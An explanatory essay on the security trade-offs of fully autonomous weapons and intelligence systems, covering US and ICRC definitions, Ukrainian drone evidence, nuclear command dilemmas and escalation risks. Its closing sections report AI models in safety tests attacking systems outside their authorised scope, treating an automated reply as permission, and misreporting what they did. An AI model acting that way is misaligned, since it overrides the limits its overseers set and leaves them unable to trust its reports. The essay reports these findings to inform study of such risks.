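# Security trade-offs of fully autonomous military and intelligence systems

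## What a fully autonomous system is and which people it removes

A fully autonomous military or intelligence system is ordered to pursue an aim, then selects and carries out its actions with no further human decision. Examples include a drone that searches a stretch of coast for missile launchers and attacks the ones it finds, and software that points satellites, analyzes their data and issues a warning of invasion. Armed forces and intelligence services have automated parts of this work for decades, but automating all of it is a newer prospect. It raises the question of how many people a state should keep involved in carrying out an order.

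Full autonomy in this sense removes everyone who comes after the commander, the person with the legal authority to order the system to act. The commander still sets the aim and the authorised scope, meaning the targets, places, times and methods that the order permits. The people removed are useful to the state, but they also endanger it because they are slow, make mistakes, and can leak information or refuse orders. The security case for or against autonomy therefore depends on what the state gains and loses by doing without them.

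### Autonomy by function

Autonomy is a property of individual functions more than of whole machines. A weapon has to navigate, find objects, select which to attack, and attack them. A cruise missile can navigate on its own to a point on the map that a person selected. Intelligence work similarly divides into collecting material, sorting it, assessing what it means, and warning someone. A program may sort a million intercepted messages while an analyst does all the assessing.

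A human's role in a system is usually described in relation to the "loop", the cycle from observation to action. A human is in the loop if a person must approve each action, on the loop if a person can watch and stop the system, and out of the loop if nobody takes part after the order is given. In a fully autonomous system, the human is out of the loop.

Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The definition that binds American forces is in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. Its glossary defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Only selecting and engaging count, so a drone that flies itself but fires at targets a person picked is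 semi-autonomous.

Under the glossary's definitions, an operator who picks out a particular formation of tanks and launches a homing missile at it is using a semi-autonomous weapon. The weapon is autonomous if the operator instead launches it at any tank of a given model in a given valley, because a class or type of target does not qualify as a "specific target group". Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the 2023 edition dropped the word "human" before "operator". This appears to change little, since the glossary defines an operator as a person.

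The term "autonomous weapon system" in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) is broader than "fully autonomous". It includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person can override, so it covers systems with a human on the loop as well as those with a human out of the loop. The directive does not require anyone to approve each attack, but its policy section requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior reviewers look for that judgment in both the planning and the execution of an attack. A commander who understood the weapon and chose the place and time of the attack might therefore meet the standard without seeing a target.

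The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, puts more weight on what the user knows. Its older definition covered weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". The weapon's sensors compare the surroundings with a "target profile", a generalised description of the thing to attack, and a match triggers the strike. The ICRC explains that the user therefore does not choose or even know the specific target. The newer wording in ICRC (2026) is close to the American one ("once activated", "without further human intervention"), but still specifies that the user cannot determine in advance whom or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where. The ICRC concludes that states need binding prohibitions and restrictions, which governments are debating at the United Nations, whereas the Pentagon relies on internal review.

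The ICRC's concern is humanitarian, but a commander who thinks only of security should also worry. A user who does not know what the weapon will hit does not know whether it will hit a friendly unit or a third country's ship.

### Decision support and automatic defences

People often confuse fully autonomous systems with two other kinds of machine, and then misapply evidence about those machines to fully autonomous systems. The main thesis of *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) is that a criticism of one type of military system does not always apply to another.

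A decision-support system recommends or ranks options and leaves the action to a person. Such systems date back to the 1970s. Wood and colleagues describe them using the observe-orient-decide-act loop, a model of decision-making that the American officer John Boyd devised. The software helps people observe and orient by turning raw data into a picture of the situation, and helps them decide by ranking courses of action. Their example is MetaConstellation, a Palantir platform that merges data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media. Its vision models track vehicles and its language models process text, and Palantir says it alerts users when conditions they have set are met. The worry about such tools is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. If an officer approves every recommendation without reading it, the system is effectively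 autonomous.

Once the crew switches it on, an older automatic defence, such as the radar-guided gun that warships carry against incoming missiles, finds, selects and shoots at targets by itself, because a missile skimming the waves leaves people too little time to decide. It is an autonomous weapon by the directive's definition, but a narrow one. Its software generally follows simple fixed rules, the target is a fast object closing on the ship, the engagement lasts seconds, and the crew can turn the gun off.

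American policy has long been more lenient towards such defences. In the 2012 edition of the directive, the Department of Defense allowed supervised weapons to defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attack, provided they did not select humans as targets. The 2023 edition limits the exemption to "materiel" (equipment) targets and extends it to networked defence and the protection of crewless vehicles and vessels. It names no particular weapon, but the ship's gun seems to qualify.

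The good record a navy might claim for its guns is weak evidence of how well a drone would hunt launchers among farmhouses. The guns work in a small, nearly empty space where almost anything that fits the target profile is hostile. During a long search over land, a drone may find things that fit the profile but aren't hostile.

### One strike and one warning

Suppose a commander orders the destruction of an enemy's mobile missile launchers along forty kilometres of coast road before dawn. When people do this work, an analyst reviews drone video, radar images and intercepted radio traffic, and reports that a shape under some trees is probably a launcher and the building next to it is probably a clinic. A lawyer considers whether the launcher is a lawful target and whether the expected harm to the clinic would be excessive. An approver, an officer authorised by the commander to release weapons,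 checks the target against protected sites and the positions of friendly units, then gives or withholds permission. An operator steers the aircraft, fires, and watches until impact, and may have a few seconds to divert the weapon if an ambulance pulls up. The analyst then studies the wreckage and reports what the weapon hit. Before any of this, a maintainer has patched the software, loaded the current library of radar signatures and repaired the camera.

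Under full autonomy, the commander gives the same order to the system, which searches the road, classifies what it detects, selects a target, attacks it and looks again. The clinic affects the outcome only if someone marked it on the map or the system's classifier recognizes it. The system can respond to the ambulance only if its designers gave it a way to react to late changes.

Now suppose the order is to give warning if a neighbouring state prepares to attack. An operator points satellites and antennas, and junior staff or software sort what comes in. An analyst assesses whether the armour near the border is there for an exercise or a war, and may give weight to details as small as cancelled leave or a shipment of blood. A lawyer checks that the collection does not include the messages of their own country's citizens. A senior analyst acts as approver, signing the warning and deciding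 who receives it. A maintainer keeps the feeds and models running. The commander receives the warning and decides whether to move forces.

In the autonomous version, the system redirects the satellites, discards nearly everything they collect, forms an assessment and sends it. If it can also raise the alert level or move forces, the case resembles the strike. If it can only warn a commander, any harm still depends on a person's decision, and the system looks to the commander like decision support. It is still fully autonomous in its own actions, because nobody chose what it collected or discarded. An intelligence system can therefore leave the decision to a human while removing everyone who would have understood the evidence and could have explained the assessment to the commander.

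### What the people contribute and what they risk

Anyone trusted with access to secrets or weapons is a potential insider, meaning someone who could use that access to cause harm. All five roles fit this definition, the maintainer perhaps most of all.

| Person | Contribution | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Brings context that the data lack; can explain a judgment and express doubt | Reads a small share of the material; may see what superiors expect; knows enough to leak a great deal |
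| Operator | Takes the last look; can abort when the scene changes | Tires and panics; may refuse an order or exceed it; at a distance, depends on a radio link that an opponent can jam |
| Approver | Gives a second opinion; knows of other units and priorities; puts a name to the decision | Adds delay; may sign without looking; becomes a bottleneck when targets come in large numbers |
| Lawyer | Applies the law to the facts of the case; protects the commander from ordering a crime | Adds delay; may let a lawful target escape through caution; knows the plan in advance |
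| Maintainer | Keeps the system working; may notice tampering or declining accuracy | Can alter the system itself, and with it every copy that receives the same update |

In most of these rows, the same trait produces both the person's contribution and the risk. An operator who can refuse an unlawful order can also refuse a lawful one. An analyst has to see the evidence to weigh it, and can then pass it on. A state can reduce the danger by vetting people, training them and dividing up access, but it cannot eliminate the danger entirely while keeping their judgment, which is why removing the person altogether has some appeal.

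How much each row matters depends on the task. Delay, for example, matters a great deal when defending a ship but little when preparing a warning that takes weeks to build. Analysts are the hardest to keep in their old role because, as Wood and colleagues observe, the volume of data from modern sensors is making some machine processing unavoidable.

Full autonomy removes people only from the steps between an order and its effect, so others still review the weapon before any order is given. Under the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, three senior officials must approve most of these weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before fielding, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this in cases of urgent military need. Lawyers review the weapon before the department buys or modifies it, and testers examine how it behaves against an adversary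 who adapts. But no lawyer considers the particular strike, such as one on a launcher beside a clinic, so the earlier review has to substitute for that judgment. Some of the department's safeguards also rely on the people whom full autonomy removes. If a weapon cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area, it must either break off or obtain "additional operator input". With no operator, it can only break off or go back to the commander.

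Maintainers are the hardest people to remove, because somebody has to notice when a fielded system stops performing as it did in tests. The directive requires such monitoring, but practice looks less consistent. The Government Accountability Office, the audit body of the US Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of them at an early stage. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, but officials who don't know who will monitor a system are poorly placed to judge that it can do without operators.

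### Where US policy stands

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on AI in national security. It ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by about 3 September, and to review it every year. No news report of an updated directive seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. NSPM-11 keeps commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable" and bars vendors from being able to switch off systems that the forces depend on. It requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. That definition does not settle whether a person must do the monitoring.

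Intelligence systems fall largely outside the directive, which excludes unarmed platforms, cyberspace capabilities and anything that is not a weapon. The June memorandum does cover them. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) names intelligence analysis among the uses, and NSPM-11 ordered a separate policy on governing AI in national security systems, also within 90 days.

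The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what to fire at, is the clearest sign of where the armed forces think they are heading. The Pentagon revised it in April 2026 and did not publish it, but Bloomberg reviewed a copy, and NDTV carried the report in June. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a human initiating actions, and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", an arrangement usually called human on the loop. It also says that the speed of future war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". However, it warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and leaves commanders responsible for complying with the law of war.

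Asked about this, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is compatible with the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the doctrine describes a possible future. But the assurance rules out less than it seems to. A ship's automatic gun selects and strikes targets, so the official's statement is true only if the gun's fixed rules do not count as AI. The doctrine also explains "in the loop" loosely enough to include someone who initiates an action by launching a weapon at a whole class of targets, without approving any particular strike. And the department could change the practice the official described without breaching the directive.

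On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command. Project Agincourt is the one-year effort to set it up. Vincent (2026) obtained a 30 November memo that calls for nominating a commander by 7 January 2027 and reaching initial capability by 1 October 2027 (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

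It is unclear how much of this needs an act of Congress. Vincent writes that Congress must authorise a new combatant command by statute. According to the National Law Review, the president can create the command under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, as with Space Command in 2019, but the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. The second account looks more reliable because it cites the statute and a precedent. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* casts doubt on whether the annual defence bill will include that legislation.

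The command's mission doesn't necessarily involve as much autonomy as its name suggests. Under the November memo, it is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap "unmanned capabilities", and an unmanned aircraft may have a pilot who makes every decision remotely by radio.

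## Speed, numbers and freedom from radio links

A remotely piloted aircraft keeps its pilot out of danger, but it still depends on the pilot's reaction time and attention, and on a radio link. The main military case for full autonomy is that in some kinds of fighting the pilot reacts too slowly, has too much to attend to, or loses the link. These are separate arguments, and a state can accept one while rejecting the others.

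### Too little time to approve

The argument from speed has three premises: some attacks do their damage within seconds or minutes of appearing on radar, a person cannot approve each response in that time, and failing to respond would be worse than the mistakes a machine would make on its own.

Suppose 40 attack drones reach a base within 60 seconds, and an officer needs 8 seconds to look at each one and approve a shot. One officer can approve 7 shots, which leaves 33 drones that nobody has fired at. Three officers can approve 21. Stopping all 40 would take six officers, even if every shot hits. If the attacker sends 80 drones, the base would need twelve, and drones are usually easier to add than trained officers.

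One officer could instead approve the whole engagement. The officer studies the radar picture for 20 seconds, decides that the formation is hostile, and authorises the guns to shoot down everything in a box of airspace for the next 40 seconds. With 40 drones, the guns must hit one a second, so their rate of fire and aim set the limit. Approval would take just as long for 80 drones. But the officer sets only the area and the time, and the system picks its own targets within them. If a friendly helicopter flies into the box halfway through, the approval covers it too, and the guns may fire on it unless the system recognises it or somebody stops them.

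Earlier warning would also help, because an officer with 320 seconds could approve all 40 shots alone. Against slow attackers, longer-range radar is therefore a substitute for autonomy. Ukraine is trying to respond faster to Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Varenikova (2026) reported in the New York Times that Ukrainian interceptor drones had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones since November. The AI locks onto the target and completes the attack. With more autonomy, the interceptors could launch as soon as radar detects a raid, which would save time and still let a person confirm the target while the interceptor is in flight.

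No such compromise exists in the last seconds before impact, so warships already carry automatic guns. Kallenborn's *Swords and Shields* notes that autonomous weapons have typically served in this kind of tactical defence. The speed argument is therefore most convincing for weapons that states already have.

### Too many machines to supervise

The argument from numbers is that a force gains by fielding more machines than its people can control. One person can attend to only a few machines at once, so each machine must do more on its own. Ukraine has a strong reason to accept this argument because Russia has far more soldiers. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a Washington think tank study based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, describes removing soldiers from direct combat as the Ukrainian military's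 central objective.

Taking soldiers out of combat does not necessarily reduce the number needed. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. People operated the machines remotely, so the attack protected soldiers but did not show that one person can run dozens of machines. Swarms, in which drones communicate and divide the work among themselves, might make that possible, but CSIS found only small experiments with them.

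The number of machines that one person can supervise depends on how often they need attention and for how long. If each machine needs eight seconds every four minutes, one operator can in theory supervise 30. In practice, machines searching the same area tend to meet the enemy at about the same time, so many would need the operator at once and some would have to wait.

Partial automation saves labour in other ways. According to CSIS, crews can learn to use self-guiding drones in 30 minutes to a day. Jajcay (2025) writes in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* that the basic course for hand-flown drones lasts about five weeks. CSIS also reports that crews using self-guiding drones often need one or two per target, down from eight or nine. These savings are possible with a person choosing every target, so they are not an argument for full autonomy.

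### Jamming and tracing

A remote operator needs a link to the machine, and an opponent can cut that link or trace it to its source. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months on a Ukrainian team flying first-person-view (FPV) drones, small single-use quadcopters that a pilot steers through video goggles. By Jajcay's count, 43 percent of sorties hit the intended target and exploded. Russian jamming brought down 31 percent. Ukrainian jamming that nobody had warned the team about accounted for another 3 percent, and interference from other drones for at least 3 percent more.

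Hills and tall buildings also block the signal, often just as the drone descends towards its target. Even a working link can lag by two to three seconds, according to CSIS, and a truck at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres in that time.

Transmissions can also give away a position. Ukrainian crews use a device called Chuyka to detect nearby Russian reconnaissance drones and sometimes intercept their video, according to *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front* (Okunev, 2026). Forces News reports that Russia's Rubicon units target Ukrainian drone operators, though a radio signal is only one way to find them.

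A drone can also resist jamming without autonomy by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which leaves no radio signal to jam and keeps the operator in full control. Such drones now make up 70 percent of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). The cable can snag, and it prevents the drone from circling or doubling back. According to Jajcay, ten kilometres of cable roughly doubled the drone's price in 2025. Over short distances, a state can still use cable to defeat jamming and keep its operators. Jamming is a stronger argument for autonomy in drones that fly 200 kilometres, which can hardly trail a cable.

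### Self-guiding drones in Ukraine

Most of the self-guidance systems Ukraine has used automate only the end of the flight. The pilot flies to the area, finds a target on the video feed and locks on. Software then steers the drone into the target, even if the link drops. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale use to 2025 for short-range FPV drones and to 2026 for mid-range ones. One such system, the TFL-1, is a module that costs under $100 and handles the last 400 to 500 metres, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*. Because a person picks the specific target, these drones would count as semi-autonomous under the American directive.

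| Guidance | Success rate | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, one team, 2024–25 | 43% of sorties | A team member (Jajcay) |
| By hand, most missions | 10–15% | Front-line operators, in interviews (CSIS) |
| By hand, highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | Front-line operators, in interviews (CSIS) |
| Self-guided at the end | 70–80% | Military and company interviewees (CSIS) |
| TFL-1, trials | 10 of 10 | Early tests (UAS Vision) |
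| TFL-1, first 20 combat uses | About 50% | The brigade that bought it (UAS Vision) |

The figure most favourable to autonomy is the estimate of 70 to 80 percent. Several interviewees agreed on it, some of them from companies in the business. It is not absurd, since the hit rate of Jajcay's team would have risen from 43 to about 68 percent if the sorties lost to jamming and interference had done as well as the rest. But guidance for the last few hundred metres mainly helps drones that lose their signal after locking on, and it doesn't help in the roughly 10 percent of sorties in which the warhead failed to explode. The size of the improvement also depends on the pilot's skill. CSIS puts it at three to four times, but it is between 1.4 and 2.7 times when measured against a highly skilled pilot.

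The TFL-1 did much worse in combat than in trials. With only twenty flights, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 73 percent, but a drop is to be expected when an enemy jams, hides and moves. The maker, The Fourth Law, told Litnarovych that the module makes missions two to five times as successful, which is a sales claim. A pilot whose battalion tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving vehicles poorly. But a pilot told Reuters that his crew needed the extra guidance to strike what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away (Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025)).

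Larger counts do not show how much self-guidance helps. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces flew 435,700 strike missions from September to November 2026 and struck 188,145 targets, according to UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026). That is 43 targets per 100 missions, the same as Jajcay's rate, but the total mixes every kind of drone and guidance. Those counting the hits also have an interest in the result, because units earn points for each hit and exchange them for equipment on the Brave1 Market, according to the website of the President of Ukraine. Specialists from Brave1 also verify the hits, according to UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck more* (2026). Nobody seems to have published a trial in which the same crews flew with and without self-guidance against the same targets and jammers. Until someone does, it is reasonable to believe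 that self-guidance helps under jamming but to distrust any specific figure for how much.

In 2026 attention moved to the Hornet, an American-made drone with a range of more than 200 kilometres. A single defence source told Janes that Ukraine used over 10,000 of them in three months, most with AI guidance (Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). The figure came without a hit rate. The deputy drone commander of one detachment told Okunev that his detachment now makes as many successful strikes in a day as it used to in a week, but he also credited better tactics, experienced crews, closer work with intelligence units and quicker decisions.

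Accounts differ on who chooses the Hornet's target. Okunev, who spent several days with a crew, describes an operator placing a cursor over a vehicle and giving a "confirm" command, which would make the drone a semi-autonomous weapon. A Janes weapons expert quoted by Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, describes launching hundreds towards a rough area and letting AI direct them onto targets "as they find them", which would make it fully autonomous. Okunev's account is the better evidence for the crew he watched, but other crews may work differently, and the same drone may operate differently once it loses its link.

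Russia may be moving the same way. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. As recently as June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War wrote that drones with machine learning still needed an operator to identify targets. The analyst Rob Lee said in UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) that automatic recognition still makes many errors. The hit rates in the table all come from drones whose targets a person chose, so they do not show how well drones perform when they select their own targets.

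### Cyber defence

The speed argument also applies to computer networks, where an attacker's software can act faster than a defender can read an alert. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief relies on the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time from a software flaw's disclosure to the first observed attack that exploits it. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. The tracker's projections are an hour by the end of 2026 and a minute by 2028. The author concludes that defenders can lose if they send each repair to a person for review.

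These figures measure how long defenders have before the first attack anywhere, not how long an attack takes inside a particular network. An hour's review uses about 4 percent of that time if defenders have a day, and all of it if they have an hour. The case for patching without review therefore depends heavily on projections. Intrusions that spread within minutes would be a better reason to remove approval, but the piece gives no measured times for them.

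Mistakes in cyber defence are often less harmful than mistakes with weapons, since an administrator can reconnect a server that the system wrongly cut off. The same piece proposes treating reversible and irreversible actions differently. But disconnecting the server behind an air-defence radar during a raid could lead to deaths, so what a system can safely do alone also depends on the purpose of the machine it acts on.

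### Decisions that can wait

Critics of the speed argument point out that few military decisions are as rushed as those in the example of 40 drones in a minute. In good conditions, strikes by Jajcay's team took about 15 minutes from request to impact. An eight-second approval is less than 1 percent of that, so removing it would hardly have made the strikes faster. For long-range attacks on Russian refineries, CSIS found that an operator usually receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages. Most intelligence work is slower still, and even the Cipher Brief article accepts that people add value in planning and analysis.

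A supporter of autonomy can reply, correctly, that delays add up when one person has to approve many requests, and that a slow task can suddenly become urgent. Weeks of watching a border may end with a missile launch that leaves only minutes to react. This justifies automating the urgent step under conditions the commander sets beforehand, but not removing the analysts from the weeks of watching.

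Another objection is that speed removes the time someone would need to stop an error. If the guns at the base fire once a second and an officer needs eight seconds to notice the helicopter and halt them, they fire eight more times. The danger also grows with distance. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own might malfunction on the way and threaten friendly forces or civilians.

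The reply is that delay also kills people. Suppose each drone that gets through kills one person, and each helicopter shot down by mistake kills four. If automatic fire stops all 33 drones that a single approving officer would have missed, it saves lives on balance unless it also destroys more than eight helicopters. In peacetime, suppose the radar shows one object that is either a drone that would kill one person or an airliner carrying 150. Firing would save lives on average only if the probability that the object was a drone were above 99.3 percent. Full autonomy can therefore be right for a base under attack even if it would have been reckless there in peacetime.

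### Opposing systems that react to each other

If both sides automate, their systems may affect each other in ways nobody intended. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists unexpected interactions between AI systems among the risks of AI. The usual comparison is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell by about 9 percent, much of it within minutes, and then largely recovered. US regulators later found that a large automated sell order had set off rapid trading among other programs.

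A military version requires only two systems that respond to each other a little too strongly. Suppose one state's system sends patrol drones closer when the neighbour's radars switch on, and the neighbour's system switches on more radars when drones approach. If each response is 20 percent larger than the one before, the responses grow about sixfold after ten steps. Ten steps take ten hours if each requires an hour of staff work, which gives a general or a diplomat time to ask what is going on, but only ten seconds if each takes a second. Both systems stay within their authorised scope throughout, and neither state could have tested its system against the other's, because each keeps its rules secret.

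Defenders of autonomy answer that designers can limit how far a system may escalate, and that a gun that fires only at objects closing on its own ship is unlikely to start such a spiral. This argument is convincing for narrow defences but less so for systems that can move forces or strike first. In 2010, an automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped stop the fall in prices. It worked because the exchange had authority over every trader in that market, but no similar authority could impose a pause on two hostile states. Each state could build a pause into its own systems, but it would have to trust the other not to attack during it.

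This also complicates the argument from speed. States need to act quickly partly because their opponents are automating. A state that automates to keep up leaves its opponent less time to decide, which gives the opponent the same reason to remove people from its decisions.

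## Acting only on a commander's orders

A soldier can refuse an order to fire, or fire without one. Supporters of full autonomy hope machines would do neither. A drone has no fear, grudges or politics, so it will not desert, join a mutiny or shoot a prisoner in revenge.

Commanders want a system that always acts when ordered to and never acts otherwise. A system can meet one of these requirements and fail the other. A drone that ignores every order never attacks without authority, while a drone that attacks everything it sees always hits what its commander wanted hit. Commanders therefore need to know how often the system fails to carry out orders, how often it acts without them, and how much harm each kind of failure does.

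### The always/never problem

Nuclear forces have had to meet both demands since the 1940s. *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Feaver's (2017) testimony to a US Senate committee, treats an "always/never dilemma" as central to nuclear command. A state needs its enemies to believe that it could always strike back, even after a devastating attack. If they think a clever first strike would leave its weapons unusable, they have a reason to strike early in a crisis. But a single accidental or unauthorised detonation could start a nuclear war, so the weapons must never go off without an order.

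American precautions on the "never" side include sensors that block detonation unless the warhead goes through the sequence of spin and altitude changes expected in intended use. Launch crews also authenticate their orders. Later in the Cold War, weapons stationed near possible battlefields also had Permissive Action Links, locks that keep a weapon inert until someone enters the right code. Any of these precautions could also stop a legitimate launch. For example, a crew may lose the code, or the enemy may destroy the headquarters that holds it.

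Precautions on the "always" side have the opposite drawback. A president can delegate launch authority to lower commanders in advance, so that destroying the capital does not disarm the country. Feaver points out that someone might then use a weapon without permission or in the confusion of battle. Arceneaux, of the University of Colorado, argues that states that delegate this ability early in a crisis endanger stability.

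To illustrate the trade-off, suppose two officers independently decide whether to obey an order, and each refuses 2 percent of lawful orders and 60 percent of unlawful ones.

| Whose agreement a launch needs | Lawful orders carried out | Unlawful orders carried out |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 98% | 40% |
| Both of two officers | 96% | 16% |
| Either of two officers | 99.96% | 64% |

Requiring both officers to approve an order blocks many more unlawful orders but nearly doubles wrongful refusals. If either officer's approval is enough, wrongful refusals almost disappear, but most unlawful orders get through.

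The trade-off arises when a state changes how many people must agree, or how sure they must be, without giving them better information. Better training, or a more reliable way to check where an order came from, could improve both sides of the trade-off. Feaver thinks earlier leaders found ways to improve the system without making the dilemma worse.

A drone's programmers must decide what it should do if its radio link fails halfway to the target. If it carries on, it may attack after the commander has called off the strike, but if it turns back, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer.

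Feaver adds that states have had the technology for decades to remove people from the nuclear launch sequence, and that every generation of strategic leaders has considered doing so "foolhardy in the extreme". He thinks people introduce risks but also opportunities to reduce them. The Soviet Union came close to removing them with Perimeter, a system for retaliating after its leaders were dead, though by most accounts it left the last step to officers in a bunker. Because Feaver's judgment concerns weapons whose misuse could end civilisation, it gives little reason to make a sailor approve each shot of a gun that defends a ship, where failing to fire is often the worse error.

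### Recognising the commander and the order

The security case for obedient machines depends on four premises: the system recognises the rightful commander, understands the order as the commander meant it, stays within its authorised scope, and receives an order it ought to carry out. If any of these is false, a machine that follows its instructions exactly can still harm the state.

A valid code shows only that the sender has the code, and an opponent may have stolen or forged it. Even an authentic message may not settle who is in command. Suppose a court removes a president, who refuses to leave and orders the army to surround the court, while the vice-president orders it to stay in barracks. Officers would telephone colleagues, consult lawyers and watch the news before deciding whom to obey. A machine with a list of authorised commanders would obey whoever is on the list, so control of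 the army would pass to whoever can edit the list. The White House memorandum on national security AI, NSPM-11, defines the chain of command as the "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, but the two sides would be disputing who is properly designated.

A designer could make the machine stop whenever two authorised people give conflicting orders. This would keep it from backing the wrong side in a constitutional crisis. During an invasion, however, one disloyal official could disarm the country by sending a contrary order.

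Understanding the order is a separate difficulty, because orders leave much unstated. An order to destroy the missile launchers on a coast road before dawn may not cover what to do if a launcher drives across the border. An officer would fill the gap by considering what the commander wants to achieve and avoid.

AI agents encountered such a gap in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave them a simulated network to attack and live internet access for downloading tools. According to OpenAI, AISI intended the agents to attack only the simulated network but had not explicitly told them how they could and could not use the internet. Some agents acted outside the network, and AISI identified the missing instruction as a possible contributing cause. A human contractor would probably have understood the limit from the nature of the job.

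A designer can make a system interpret orders more literally or more freely. A literal system stops when events depart from what its orders describe, so it fails to carry out some orders. A system that infers what the commander would want can continue, but it may infer permission the commander never gave. Longer orders help, but no commander can list everything that might happen on a three-day mission.

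### Staying within the authorised scope

Unclear orders cannot explain all the overstepping that testers found in 2026. In July, AISI said that every model it tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI defined cheating as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve a goal. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August AISI documented 19 unsanctioned actions by models from two companies, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

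AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, in a simulation before its release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. AISI then explicitly restricted the model to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed such attacks.

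Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it wrote in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking permission is useful only if the system can tell who is entitled to grant it.

OpenAI found the problem in its own tests of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the model's October release. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes acted without asking permission and failed to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication. The model had also become less "lazy" on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had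 to choose between more persistence and less risk of unauthorised behaviour.

That choice is a commercial version of the always/never problem. A more persistent model finishes more tasks but has more chances to exceed its limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) covers a successor that the company did release. The release shows that OpenAI considered the successor acceptable, but not that it always stays in scope.

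An army could object that none of this is about weapons. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such attacks, and warned that Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. A ship's gun with fixed rules cannot plan, so it could not do anything comparable. Engineers can also confine some machines physically. A drone with fuel for 50 kilometres cannot attack a city 500 kilometres away, whatever its software does.

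OpenAI also ranked the models differently in its own tests of web browsing and office work, where Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take unauthorised or destructive actions. Both results can be correct, because a model may behave well in one setting and badly in another. Nobody should therefore apply the 29.2 percent figure to a military system, and an army should be equally wary of good results from tests of office work.

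The tests are still relevant to armed forces that buy general-purpose models, a practice NSPM-11 encourages by directing agencies to adapt commercial and open-source AI. The tests show that such models do not reliably stay within the limits set by their instructions, and that more capable models are not necessarily more obedient.

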